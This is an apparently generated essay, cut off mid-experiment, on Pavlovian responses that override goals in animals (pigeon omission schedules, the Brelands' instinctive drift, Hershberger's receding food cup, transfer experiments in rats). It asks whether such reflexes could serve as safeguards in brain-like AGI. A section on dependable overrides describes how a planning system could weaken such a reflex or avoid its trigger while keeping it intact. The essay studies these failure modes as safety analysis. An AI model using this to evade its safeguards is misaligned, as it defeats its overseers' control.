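# Pavlovian Misbehavior: Hardwired Responses That Override Goals, and Whether They Could Serve as Safeguards in Brain-like AGI

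## Responses triggered by cues and actions chosen for their results

If a small key lights up before each delivery of grain, a hungry pigeon will start to peck the key. It keeps pecking even after an experimenter makes every peck cancel the grain, although it would get the grain if it didn't peck. Pigeons learn from the results of their actions in other tasks, so why do they keep pecking here when it only loses them food?

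Psychologists call the pigeon's persistence negative automaintenance. It is a standard example of what Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, call Pavlovian misbehavior. A Pavlovian response has a largely innate form, and a cue for something good or bad triggers it regardless of what the response brings about. A response that persists despite its bad consequences is a nuisance to a pigeon, but it might look useful to someone who wants a machine to stop before it does damage, whatever the machine is planning. Whether it would be useful depends on how such responses arise, what triggers them and what can weaken them.

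### Two contingencies

In a Pavlovian procedure, the outcome follows a cue regardless of what the animal does. Pavlov's dog gets meat after the bell whether or not it salivates. In an instrumental procedure, the outcome depends on the animal's action, as when a rat gets a food pellet for pressing a lever. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes instrumental learning as comparing the probability of the outcome if the animal acts with its probability if the animal does not. For the rat, the first probability is high and the second is zero. For Pavlov's dog, the two are equal, so the dog gains nothing by salivating. For the pigeon whose grain is cancelled when it pecks, the probability is 0 with a peck and 1 without, so an animal guided only by this comparison would stop pecking.

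A Pavlovian response is distinct from the Pavlovian training procedure. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) defines the response by its cause: a cue that predicts an outcome elicits the response directly, regardless of how the response affects that outcome. Most of the movement is innate but the trigger is learned, whereas in a simple reflex, such as pulling back from something painful, the trigger is innate too. Pigeons, for example, hatch with a tendency to peck at food, but they learn which objects predict food and can come to peck at lit plastic.

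In ordinary training, an observer cannot tell which kind of learning is at work. When a pigeon pecks a lit key and then receives grain, the light may have drawn the peck, or earlier grain may have strengthened it. An omission schedule can separate the two by cancelling the reward whenever the response occurs. Reward then never follows the response, so it cannot be what keeps the response going. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (Lewon and Domjan, 2026), the psychologist Fred Sheffield first used the method on salivation, withholding food on any trial in which a dog salivated to the cue. One of his dogs, Vicki, was still salivating after 800 trials on this schedule.

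Pavlovian learning can occur without instrumental learning, but nobody has found a test that guarantees instrumental learning without Pavlovian learning. An instrumental action always happens in the presence of some sights and sounds, and if the action is rewarded, those sights and sounds precede the reward too. Some experimenters tried to keep the cues the same for two different actions by having rats push a single rod left or right, but Lewon and Domjan point out that even the two directions expose the rat to different spatial cues.

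Most everyday behaviour is a mixture for the same reason. Someone who walks towards a bakery may have decided to buy bread, or the smell may be drawing them in. Usually both are true, and they favour the same action. The person's goals and the pull of the smell conflict when the person is on a diet and late for work. Dayan and colleagues give a similar example, a cream bun on the way to the office, and suggest that some apparent human short-sightedness is Pavlovian approach to whatever is near and tempting. They do not offer this as the whole explanation, and people also discount the future inconsistently in purely cognitive tasks, where there is nothing to approach.

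### The value of a situation and the value of an action

The pigeon's predicament becomes clearer with two quantities from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward. The state value, V, is the outcome that the animal expects in a situation, averaged over whatever it tends to do there. The action value, Q, is the outcome that it expects from one particular action in that situation. A simple rule updates V after each trial:

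V ← V + η(r − V)

Here r is the reward the animal received and η, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. V changes by a fraction η of this error, rising when the reward is better than expected and falling when it is worse. Each Q follows the same rule but changes only on trials in which the animal took the corresponding action.

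Suppose η is 0.5, grain counts as 1 and no grain as 0, and all values start at zero. The pigeon holds back on the first two trials and pecks on the third.

| Trial | Behaviour | r | V (lit key) | Q (hold back) | Q (peck) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds back | 1 | 0 + 0.5(1 − 0) = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | holds back | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | pecks | 0 | 0.75 + 0.5(0 − 0.75) = 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |

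After three trials, the action value is 0.75 for holding back and 0 for pecking. But V is still well above zero, since grain followed the light on two of the three trials. In the model of Dayan and colleagues, the innate urge to peck grows with V and does not depend on Q for pecking. A weight ω sets how strongly this urge influences behavior relative to the action values, so the bird can still peck after learning that holding back is better.

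The table also shows why the pecking need not keep escalating. When the bird pecks, it loses the grain, which lowers V and weakens the next urge to peck, but when it holds back, it gets the grain, which raises V and strengthens the urge again.

### Goal-directed and habitual control

Instrumental control can be goal-directed or habitual. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) call behaviour goal-directed when it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. Habitual behaviour results from past reward and no longer depends on the outcome's current value.

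The usual way to test whether an action is chosen for its result is to make the result less desirable after training and see whether the action declines. In one human experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, Valentin and colleagues taught people two actions that earned different foods, then fed them one of the foods until they would eat no more. People then cut back on the action that had earned that food, even though the test provided no food and so gave them no chance to learn anything new. Tricomi and colleagues found that people who had trained only a little adjusted in this way, but people who had trained at length did not, because they had acquired a habit.

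The goal-directed controller uses a model of the task to search forward through a tree of possible actions and their consequences. This makes it flexible but takes a lot of computation. The habitual controller looks up stored values, like those in the Q column of the table above. This is quick, but the values become outdated when the world changes.

Habits and Pavlovian responses are easy to confuse because both look automatic and both can persist when they no longer serve the animal. A habit forms because a movement was rewarded, and almost any other movement could have become a habit in the same way. But reward for pecking does not explain a Pavlovian peck that has cancelled the food since the first trial.

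### Why fix a response in advance

An animal that can learn any action has to find the good ones. Dayan and Seymour (2009), in *Values and actions in aversion*, treat this as the drawback of flexibility and regard Pavlovian responses as evolution's way around it. Trial and error works well enough for finding out which lever gives food, but badly for finding out how to respond to a hawk, since the first error may be fatal. An innate response spares the animal this search because it was selected over many generations, as ancestors that reacted differently were less likely to survive. Guitart-Masip, Duzel and colleagues, in *Action versus valence in decision making*, compare the result to prior knowledge. It can slow learning in an unusual environment, but they consider this a small drawback compared with the learning it makes unnecessary.

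Pavlovian responses can fail when present conditions differ from past ones. *Prospective and Pavlovian mechanisms in aversive behaviour* models threat behaviour with a Pavlovian controller that always picks the same innate reaction to a given stimulus and a goal-directed controller that can choose among several. Pecking at things that signal grain served pigeons well until experimenters arranged for the pecks to take the grain away. Dayan and colleagues add that the two systems can serve the same goal. In the pigeon, both work to obtain grain, but the Pavlovian system has only a small, rigid set of movements for doing so.

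The hardwired responses to rewards are mostly approach, followed by eating or whatever else the reward calls for. Responses to threats are less predictable. An animal may withdraw, freeze or, in extreme circumstances, attack. Dayan and colleagues give this variety as a reason why researchers had run few omission-style experiments with punishment, because there is no single response to build the schedule around. They do cite a 1967 result in which squirrel monkeys punished for biting a restraining leash tended to bite it more. The punishment was itself a threat, and biting is one way monkeys respond to threats.

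### Three places where hardwired circuitry can act

The built-in responses described so far are movements. Innate circuitry can also influence behaviour less directly, and the kind of influence is important to the question of safeguards.

Circuitry that controls movement in the moment produces the peck or the freezing by driving the muscles or holding them still. The animal can't carry out its plan until the response ends.

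Circuitry that influences how plans are evaluated leaves the choice of movement open. A person rates a route that passes a tap more highly when thirsty than after drinking. They still have to work out the route, and may choose any of several or decide that something else matters more.

The signal that drives learning is r in the update rule. Some circuitry has to assign a positive r to grain and a negative r to an electric shock, and a newborn animal has had no chance to learn these values. The circuitry that sets r affects what the animal does next time by changing V and Q, but it doesn't control the current movement.

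Touching a hot stove can have three effects: the hand jerks back, the thought of leaning on the stove loses its appeal, and the cook is more careful the next day. The jerk needs no training, but the reflex can produce no other movement. A learning signal can shape anything the learner can do, but it requires experience, and it strengthens whatever avoids the penalty, including behaviour nobody intended. Only the first effect, direct control of movement, is an override, meaning a built-in response that determines behaviour at a given moment whatever the current plan. Strong competing considerations can outweigh a bad evaluation of a thought or a remembered penalty.

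### What a dependable override would need

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the breadth of human competence. Brain-like AGI would run learning and motivation algorithms similar to those of the human brain. The term comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and learns on a large scale, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and contains specific evolved reflexes. Engineers building a machine on that plan would have to write the hardwired part themselves, and they could include a reflex that, for example, halts the machine whenever it predicts injury to a person. To be dependable, such a reflex would have to trigger when it should, produce a response that is safe in that situation, persist as the machine learns,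 and be hard to work around.

Specifying the trigger is harder than it sounds, because in animals it is usually a learned prediction, and the state of the body can change the value of the predicted outcome. Dayan and Berridge discuss an experiment by Robinson and Berridge in which a lever appeared just before brine three times as salty as seawater was squirted into a rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. On a later day, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic salt deprivation, which these rats had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it before they had tasted any more salt. Their engagement with it rose more than tenfold. The response had reversed, although the lever and the rats' past experience with it were unchanged. This flexibility helps an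 animal that is short of salt, but a safeguard that worked the same way could reverse too.

No movement is safe in every situation. Freezing may save an animal from a predator that notices motion, but it will not help a driver in the middle of a junction. Halting seems cautious for a machine, but it could be dangerous with a patient half lifted out of bed. A threat signal can even produce more of the behaviour it was supposed to prevent, as it did in the squirrel monkeys.

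Learning can weaken a response in two ways. First, the cue may stop predicting anything, which lowers V and weakens the urge. A danger signal could lose its force this way if the reflex always averts the danger. Second, the weight ω may drop. Dayan and colleagues think that evolution largely sets this weight, but that to the extent it can change, it should follow the animal's experience of how well its Pavlovian responses have served it. The pigeons partly bear out the worry that learning can weaken a response, since some learned to refrain from pecking while others kept pecking at a substantial rate (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014, *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*).

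A response can also persist in full without protecting anything. Lesaint and colleagues report that the birds that could not stop pecking were able to shift their pecks to another lit key, where pecking did no harm, so they could still eat. A machine that found an equivalent manoeuvre would keep its safety reflex but could still do what the reflex was meant to prevent. Planning probably makes this more likely. Dayan and colleagues conjectured that a controller that searches ahead would find Pavlovian errors easier to eliminate, because the damage shows up in the search. For the planner, a safety reflex that blocks the goal is another error of that sort. It would not even have to suppress the reflex if it could find a route on which the trigger never appeared.

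## Animal experiments in which approaching food loses it

### Autoshaping and the omission schedule

The pigeon experiments began as an attempt to save labour. Experimenters who wanted a pigeon to peck a key usually had to shape the behaviour, rewarding the bird for facing the key, then for moving closer, and so on until it pecked. In *Auto-shaping of the pigeon's key-peck*, Brown and Jenkins (1968) instead lit the key briefly and then presented grain, regardless of what the bird had done. Psychologists now call this procedure autoshaping. Lewon and Domjan report that 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key at least once in 160 trials, and that most first pecked it between trials 20 and 40.

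Pigeons did not reliably start pecking if the grain came before the light, or if light and grain came at unrelated times. The first peck therefore depended on the light predicting food. Reward for pecking cannot explain the first peck, because the bird had not pecked before, but it could explain the later ones.

A year later, the psychologists Williams and Williams removed that possibility with an omission schedule. The key lit up for six seconds before the grain was due, but a peck immediately turned off the light and cancelled the grain. Ten of their 13 pigeons were on this schedule from the first time they saw the light paired with grain. All ten began to peck, and nine kept pecking. The other three had already learned to peck on a schedule in which grain followed a peck. They pecked slightly less often once pecks cancelled the grain, but continued for more than 1,000 trials.

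A single peck forfeits the grain for that trial, so the share of trials on which a bird pecks equals the share of food it loses. According to Lesaint and colleagues, one pigeon, P19, collected more than 90 per cent of the grain, so it must have pecked on fewer than one trial in ten. The others lost more, though most still got more than half. *The role of positive conditioned reinforcement in the maintenance of keypecking* (Schwartz, 1972) reports a follow-up experiment in which the most restrained pigeon pecked on 47 per cent of trials, a higher rate than ten of the 13 original birds had kept up. A typical bird in the 1969 experiment gave up a good deal of food for nothing, but it did not peck every time the light came on.

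Schwartz wanted to know whether the pecking might be instrumental. In the original schedule, if a bird didn't peck during a trial, the key went dark just before the grain arrived. Darkness might therefore have become rewarding in itself, and the birds might have pecked because pecking darkened the key too. This could also explain why the pecking came and went. As pecks darkened the key without bringing food, darkness would gradually become less rewarding and the birds would peck less. Darkness would then be followed by grain more often, which would make it rewarding again.

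To test whether darkness was rewarding the pecks, Schwartz left the key lit until the bird had finished its four seconds of access to grain, so that darkness now signalled the end of food. For two of his four pigeons, the light also stayed on for the full six seconds whatever the bird did. Those two pecked on 66 and 65 per cent of trials, while the two whose pecks still darkened the key pecked on 50 and 47 per cent. Pecking should have collapsed if darkness had been the reward.

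Williams and Williams also gave the birds a second, harmless key, which lit up at the same time as the key that cancelled the grain when pecked. When the two keys' roles were swapped without any signal, the birds soon moved their pecks to whichever key was now harmless. Learning from consequences could explain this shift, but so could a difference in how well the keys predicted food. Grain followed the harmless key even when the bird pecked it, so that key was the better predictor, and in simulations by Lesaint and colleagues this difference is enough to move the pecks.

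Another key stayed lit all the time, changing only its position between trials. Birds pecked it when it was the only lit key, but it did not draw their pecks away from a key that lit up shortly before food was due. So a light that comes on when food is about to arrive attracts the birds most.

### Sensitivity to the cost of pecking

A pigeon may keep pecking because it never learns that pecking cancels the grain. The basic omission schedule cannot show whether the bird has learned this, even if pecking falls, because the cancelled trials also lower the state value V, which would reduce pecking without any such learning.

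In *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, Schwartz and Williams tested whether pigeons keep pecking only because they haven't learned that pecking loses them food. Each bird was shown a red key, where a peck cancelled the grain, and a white key, where pecking had no effect. With the white key, the experimenters supplied grain only as often as the bird had obtained it with the red key. The two colors therefore predicted grain equally well, and any difference in pecking had to come from the effect of a peck. The pigeons were sensitive to that effect but still pecked the red key. This is strong evidence for a conflict between two kinds of control, because ignorance of the consequences is unlikely to explain the pecking.

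### How long the pecking lasts

Other experiments have found much less persistence. In a later experiment with crows and pigeons, eight pigeons went from a schedule on which pecking produced food to one on which it cancelled the food. Six of them eventually pecked little or not at all. They pecked consistently once pecking produced food again, so they had not lost interest in the key or the food.

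Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen (2006), in *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective*, reached a similar result with twelve pigeons. Over 17 to 27 sessions on an omission schedule, pecking almost disappeared, falling to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute. According to Lesaint and colleagues, Sanabria's team reported that the remaining pecking did not differ significantly from pecking after extinction, a procedure in which the light still comes on but food never follows it. If so, the pairings of light and grain that still occur on an omission schedule were adding little or nothing to the pecking.

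The birds in these experiments had very different training histories. This may affect how fast pecking declines, but it doesn't explain why beginners stopped in one laboratory and carried on in another. In the experiment with crows and pigeons, inexperienced pigeons gave up quickly, and pigeons with long training gave up much more slowly. But most of the persistent birds in Williams and Williams's experiment were beginners, and so were all four of Schwartz's. Sanabria and colleagues gave some of their pigeons 14 to 16 sessions of autoshaping beforehand, others between 168 and 237, and others a few sessions of ordinary instrumental training, and pecking nearly vanished in every group.

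The procedures also differed. Williams and Williams turned the key light off at the first peck, but Sanabria and colleagues left it on for a fixed period, so their birds could peck many times in one trial. This cannot be the whole explanation either, because two of Schwartz's four pigeons also had a key light that stayed on when they pecked, and they were the most persistent of the four. However, Schwartz left the key lit while the birds ate, which he thought had strengthened the link between key and grain.

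Some of the disagreement may come from how the experimenters measured pecking. Schwartz reported the proportion of trials with at least one peck, while Sanabria and colleagues reported pecks per minute. A low rate of pecking can go with a modest loss of food or a larger one, depending on how the pecks are spread over the trials. For example, a pigeon that pecks once at each of ten lights gets no grain, while a pigeon that pecks ten times at one light and ignores the other nine has the same pecking rate but gets nine-tenths of its grain.

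Woodard, Ballinger and Bitterman (1974), in *Autoshaping*, kept two scores for this reason among others, one for the number of trials with any peck and one for repeated pecking. They also compared schedules within each bird. They first trained pigeons to peck keys of three colours, then changed the rules so that one colour led to food only if the bird pecked, another only if it didn't, and the third never. A pigeon that is slow to give up an old habit will peck for a while on any schedule, so only pecking above the level seen with the third colour is evidence that the occasional pairing of light and food is maintaining the response.

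Key counts can also miss part of the response, because the switch behind the key registers only pecks that land on it with enough force. Experimenters who watched the whole bird under an omission schedule reported that a light signaling food strongly controlled approach to the key and pecking motions, however often the bird hit the key. A pigeon that has learned to stop short of the key may therefore record few pecks while the light still draws it toward the key. Because that bird gets its grain, the low count correctly reflects how little food it loses, but can understate how much of the Pavlovian response remains.

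The pigeons themselves may also have differed. Lesaint and colleagues simulated both the persistent birds and the restrained ones mainly by changing how strongly the cue's attraction influenced each bird's choices. They tuned the simulations by hand, so the results show that individual differences could have produced the conflicting findings, but not that they did. The groups were also small (13 birds in 1969, four in Schwartz's experiment and 12 in 2006), so a few unusual pigeons could have changed the results of any of these experiments.

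The evidence that pigeons start pecking is much firmer than the evidence that they keep pecking. Nearly every pigeon begins to peck a light that predicts grain, including pigeons whose pecks have only ever lost them food. Some then peck on more than half of all trials until the experiment ends, while others nearly stop.

### Feeding movements without practice

If the lit key triggers a built-in feeding response, the pecks should look like feeding and change little in response to reward. Schwartz and Williams (1972) tested this in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* by timing individual pecks. On the omission schedule, most lasted less than 20 milliseconds. A pigeon's early pecks were short on every procedure they tried. When food depended on peck duration, the birds changed how often they made long pecks but not short ones. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks come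 from the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and increase whenever food is presented, whereas long pecks depend on their consequences.

This would explain why cancelling the grain has so little effect on some birds, since the omission schedule penalizes a movement that rewards and penalties barely affect. It also means that two birds hitting the same key may be doing different things, and an experimenter who counts only switch closures would treat them as the same. The distinction does not resolve the whole dispute about persistence, though. Pigeons with years of reward for pecking should make plenty of long, reward-sensitive pecks, yet in the experiment with crows and pigeons they were the slowest to stop pecking.

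A comparison of food with electric shock gives further evidence that pecking depends on the kind of outcome a signal predicts. In *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance* (1973), a lit key preceded either food or shock, and a peck prevented whichever was coming. When different colours signalled the two outcomes, the pigeons pecked the food colour and lost the food, but left the shock colour alone and received the shock. Birds that pecked according to the results would have done the opposite. Since a peck cancelled the outcome in both cases, the difference must lie in what the light predicted. Before the colours distinguished food from shock, pigeons pecked on about half of the trials when the shock was weak and on none when it was strong.

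These results don't prove that the form of the peck is innate. An adult pigeon has eaten thousands of grains, and it might peck at a signal for grain because pecking at grain has always been followed by swallowing it. To rule this out, experimenters raised newly hatched chicks by force-feeding them food and water, so the chicks never had the chance to approach or touch either themselves. In an omission experiment, they also put food, water or sand directly into the chick's mouth after a key lit up.

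The chicks approached the key and made feeding movements towards it when it signalled food, and visibly different drinking movements when it signalled water. A key that signalled sand had no such effect, and neither did a key that lit up at times unrelated to food or water. Food in the mouth did not itself produce these movements, so the chicks were not copying what they did when food arrived. They had also never used the movements to get a meal, so reward for earlier meals cannot explain them. The procedure kept the chicks from approaching and touching food and water, but not from all pecking, so they may have practised pecking in general. That would still not explain why a light that signalled water produced drinking movements.

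Rats' responses also depend on the outcome. Lewon and Domjan describe an experiment in which rats licked and gnawed a lever that slid into the cage before each delivery of food. When the lever instead preceded rewarding electrical stimulation of the brain, other rats mostly sniffed and pawed it. The type of cue also changes the response. Rats approached a light that signalled food, but when a clicking sound signalled food, they went to the food cup and explored it. A hardwired response can thus take several forms, depending on the expected outcome and the cue.

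### Animals that mastered a task and then lost it

Pigeons on an omission schedule may never behave well, but the animals that Keller and Marian Breland trained in Arkansas often did at first and then got worse. The Brelands were psychologists whose business supplied trained animals for fairs, museums, shop windows and television commercials. They had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species by 1961, mostly with success, and *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes the failures.

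The Brelands used food to train a tame raccoon with a good appetite. It easily learned to pick up a coin, but it had trouble letting go when it had to drop the coin into a metal box. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and held it for several seconds before finally dropping it and getting its food. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent up to several minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing earned no food but grew worse over time, and the Brelands had to abandon their planned exhibit of a raccoon saving money.

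Pigs learned a similar routine, carrying large wooden coins a few feet to a piggy bank and usually depositing four or five for one reward. At first they ran back and forth, carrying each coin quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months, one pig after another began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually a pig could take about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and one worked so slowly that it did not earn enough to eat in a day. The Brelands first suspected a lack of appetite, but making the pigs much hungrier made the problem worse.

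In one chicken exhibit, a hen pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule with a toy inside. The capsule rolled down a slide, and she had to peck it off the end towards the customer. About a fifth of the hens failed because they seized the capsules, dragged them back into the cage and pounded them on the floor. Some did this with more than half of their capsules. The behaviour rarely appeared while the trainers were still placing the capsules by hand, and usually began once the capsules rolled down the slide.

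The Brelands called the pattern instinctive drift, because each animal had drifted from the trained action towards something its species does to get food. Raccoons rub and wash their prey, pigs root, and chickens hammer at seed pods and insects. A Pavlovian account can explain why the animals learned the task first and failed at it later, which the name alone does not. Each time a pig is fed for depositing its coins, the coins are again paired with food. Successful training therefore makes the coin a stronger food cue, until the pig starts rooting at it as if it were food. Hunger would add to the effect by raising the value of the food that the coin predicts.

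The pig's rooting is harder to explain by accidental reward. A pig that carried its coins directly would have eaten much sooner, so learning from reward should have favoured direct carrying, even though food eventually followed the rooting too. The Brelands allowed that accidental reward might explain another of their exhibits, in which chickens waiting on a platform for food scratched at the floor about twice a second. The scratching took effort but lost the birds no food, since they had to stand there for the full 15 seconds anyway.

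The paper has obvious limits as evidence. The Brelands were solving commercial problems, and they ran no comparison with coins that had never preceded food. They chose their cases "more or less at random" from a much larger number and gave few counts. The pigs and raccoon also only delayed their food, whereas a pigeon on an omission schedule loses it. Still, the misbehaviour was large and repeated, and the animals had already shown they could do the task. The type of object also seems to have mattered. Raccoons reportedly had no such trouble learning to put a basketball into a basket, because the ball was too big to handle like food.

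### The receding food cup

In the experiments described so far, the animal reaches whatever attracts it: the pigeon hits the key, and the pig gets its snout on the coin. In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) built a runway where an animal could not reach food by approaching it. The title refers to Lewis Carroll's Alice, who can reach things on the other side of the mirror only by walking away from them.

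Hershberger trained 40 hungry male chicks, four days old, to eat from a cup in a long, narrow alley. Photocells then tracked each chick's position, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did. If the cup is 20 centimetres away and such a chick walks 5 centimetres towards it, the cup retreats 10 centimetres and the gap grows to 25. If the chick instead walks 5 centimetres away, the cup follows 10 centimetres and the gap shrinks to 15. The chick can therefore reach the food only by walking 20 centimetres away from it.

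For the remaining chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did. Walking 5 centimetres towards it closed the gap by 2.5, so an ordinary approach worked but took twice the distance. The comparison is informative because their cup also slid away as they approached. If moving food merely frightened or confused the chicks, both groups should have done badly.

Hershberger divided each half again. For some chicks, the cup moved while the walls of the alley stayed still. For others, the cup was part of a box that surrounded the chick, and the whole box moved, so everything the chick could see shifted together. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with up to a minute per trial. It started close to the cup and moved to a more distant starting point only after four successes in a row. At the end, Hershberger switched the motor off and gave each chick ten trials with a cup that stood still.

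| What moved | Distance relative to the chick | Trials on which the chick reached the food | Mean time per trial | Success with a still cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole surroundings | Twice as far | 22% | 52 seconds | 97% |
| Cup only | Twice as far | 35% | 48 seconds | 100% |
| Whole surroundings | Half as far | 94% | 10 seconds | 96% |
| Cup only | Half as far | 99% | 4 seconds | 100% |

The worst chick in each half-distance group did better than the best chick in the corresponding double-distance group. Weakness or lack of interest did not cause the failures, because some of the unsuccessful chicks ran after the cup so fast that they slipped and fell. They also did better with the still cup, which was new to them, than they had in the reversed alley after 100 trials.

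Half of the chicks in the moving box with the doubled distance never succeeded four times in a row, even from the closest starting point, 7.6 centimetres from the food. The more active ones chased the cup to the end of the alley, where a safety switch turned off the light. When the experimenter put them back, they did it again, up to five times in a single trial.

Almost all of the chicks for whom only the cup moved passed the test at the most distant starting point, but then got worse. Hershberger attributes both the success and the decline to a piece of glitter tape on the wall, which marked the one place where chick and cup would meet. The wall did not move, so a chick could walk to the tape and find the cup beside it. As the chicks became more skilled, they began to turn towards the cup before they reached the tape, and as soon as they turned, they chased it away.

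Hershberger compares the chicks' task with a detour problem, in which an animal must walk around the end of a barrier to reach food that it can see. In a detour, the animal gets further from the food as it approaches the end of the barrier. In the runway, the cup came closer with every correct step, so the temptation was greatest just before the chick succeeded. Many of the chicks ran in circles between the tape and the retreating cup. Some appeared to stalk the cup, walking slowly away from it while pecking at the wall, then turning and lunging.

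One bird, Chick No. 3, largely solved the harder version in which all the surroundings moved, succeeding on all but six of its last 60 trials. It walked sideways, facing the wall, with its neck stretched and its head up, and seemed to be looking above the cup. In its group, the glitter tape hung directly over the cup and moved with it. The chick sidestepped to the left until the tape was straight in front of it, then stopped, lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too early or too late, it saw the cup off to one side and chased it away like the others, but it soon gave up and returned to sidestepping.

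Chick No. 3 had learned to avoid looking at the food, not to walk away from food it was looking at. Its approach response was intact and reappeared whenever the cup came into view in the wrong place, so Hershberger writes that the successful chicks had reorganised the task rather than themselves. The method worked because his alley happened to have a landmark above the cup, which the chick could use to judge where to stop. Without the landmark, a chick that kept its eyes off the food could have walked past it.

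### Reversed feedback or Pavlovian approach

Hershberger explains the chasing using William Powers's theory that organisms act by controlling what they perceive, rather than as a Pavlovian response. On this view, a chick approaching a cup aims to see the cup grow larger, and its legs respond automatically to the difference between what it sees and what it aims to see, much as a heater responds to the difference between the room's temperature and the thermostat setting. Walking forwards normally reduces this difference, which engineers call negative feedback. But when the cup moves twice as far as the chick, walking forwards increases the difference, which drives more walking and increases it further.

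On the Pavlovian account, the chick approaches because the cup predicts a meal, and the runway is an omission schedule for walking. Lesaint and colleagues list Hershberger's chicks, along with the pigeons, as a possible example of conflict between Pavlovian and instrumental control. This account is plausible, but it needs more support for walking than for salivation or a 20-millisecond peck because, as Dayan and colleagues point out, locomotion can be under either Pavlovian or instrumental control.

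Most of Hershberger's results fit both accounts. Both predict that the chick fails when the cup moves twice as far as it does and succeeds when the cup moves half as far. Both can also explain Chick No. 3, since looking away from the cup removes the visual error that drives the legs in one account and the cue that triggers approach in the other. The declining performance of the chicks that had learned to use the tape fits a growing pull from nearby food, and Hershberger describes it as a conflict between going to the tape and going to the cup. He differs from a Pavlovian theorist over what happens once the chick heads for the cup instead of the tape.

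The behaviour of one of the less successful birds supports his account. Chick No. 6 also learned to sidestep, but it often overshot, and the moving cup hit it several times. It became afraid of the cup and tried to flee, but in the reversed alley the cup followed at twice its speed, so it could escape no better than the others could approach. A reversed feedback loop would be expected to defeat escape as well as approach. However, a Pavlovian theorist can reply that fleeing a threatening object is as much a built-in response as approaching food. The evidence also comes from only one chick.

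A better test would replace the food cup with something chicks have no innate tendency to approach, such as a plain mark that they had learned to visit for food delivered elsewhere. If reversed feedback is the problem, they should keep driving the mark away by walking towards it, as persistently as they did with the cup. If the sight of food is the problem, they should learn to walk the other way more easily than they did with the cup. The converse test would keep visual feedback normal and put food behind a barrier, so that the chicks could not reach it by walking straight towards it. Hershberger's experiment included neither condition.

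His explanation also cannot account for the pigeons' behavior. A pigeon that walks towards a lit key gets closer to it, and its beak lands where it aimed. The movement involves no reversed feedback; the apparatus simply withholds grain afterwards. Unlike the runway, the omission schedule therefore isolates a response that the animal carries out perfectly and that still loses it food. But the response is a very small action, and the result is little evidence of whether an animal would walk away from food it could see.

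The chicks' age also limits the result. They were two weeks old when testing ended, and had lived in small cages that were dark for most of every hour and left little room to walk. Hershberger chose such young birds so that they would bring few habits to the alley. He accepts that an animal could in principle reorganise its control system given enough time, though none of his chicks did. An adult hen might learn the reversed alley faster because she is more capable, or more slowly because walking towards food has worked all her life.

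## Transfer experiments: how a separately trained cue changes a learned action

The pigeon's key and the chick's food cup predicted food and also gave the animal something to peck or chase. Many cues offer no such target but can still influence behavior. A school lunch bell predicts food, and it may make pupils pack their bags faster, even though they learned to pack for other reasons. Psychologists study this influence with Pavlovian-instrumental transfer (PIT) experiments, in which a cue paired with an outcome in one set of sessions changes an action the animal learned in another.

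### Two kinds of training and a test without reward

Corbit and Balleine (2005), in *Double Dissociation of Basolateral and Central Amygdala Lesions*, used a typical version with rats. They began with instrumental training, in which hungry rats learned to press two levers in separate sessions, one for food pellets and the other for sugar solution. At first every press produced a reward, but by the end only about one in ten did.

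The rats then received Pavlovian training, in which the food did not depend on what they did. A tone or white noise played for two minutes at a time, during which one of the two foods arrived every 30 seconds on average. Half the rats heard the tone with pellets and the noise with sugar, and the other half had the opposite pairing. In the test, the rats had a lever again and the sounds played at intervals, but no food arrived.

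Suppose a rat presses a lever faster when a tone comes on. Before the test it had never pressed a lever during the tone, and in the test no press earned anything, so the increase can't come from direct reward for pressing during the tone. The rat must be combining what it learned about the tone with what it learned about the lever. If the experimenters had played the tone during lever training, the rat could have learned that pressing during the tone earned food, which would be ordinary instrumental learning.

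The separation also distinguishes PIT from the go/no-go tasks that psychologists give to people. Queirazza, Steele and colleagues (2023) point out in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging signatures of Pavlovian and instrumental valuation systems* that a single cue in those tasks signals both the predicted outcome and the required action, and that feedback keeps changing what people expect from the cue.

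Experimenters usually measure transfer as the number of presses during a cue minus the number during a similar period without it. *Pavlovian to instrumental transfer* (Holmes, Marchand and Coutureau, 2010) pooled data from many experiments and found that the size of the effect varied with the order and amount of Pavlovian and instrumental training.

### Specific and general transfer

A cue for food can affect lever pressing in two ways. In specific transfer, it favours the action that earns the same outcome, so a tone paired with pellets makes a rat more likely to press the lever that earns pellets. In general transfer, it invigorates actions more broadly. According to Campese and Laurent (2023) in *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*, general transfer occurs only when the cue and the action both concern good outcomes or both concern bad ones.

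To measure both in the same animal, Corbit and Balleine ran a second experiment with three sounds and three foods. Each rat could earn two of the foods by pressing levers. The third food came only with its sound, so that sound could not direct the rat to a lever that earned the same food, and any extra pressing it caused had to be general.

One group of rats had lost cells in the basolateral complex of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in learning about rewards and threats. Another group had lost cells in the amygdala's central nucleus. A third group had sham surgery, which left the amygdala intact.

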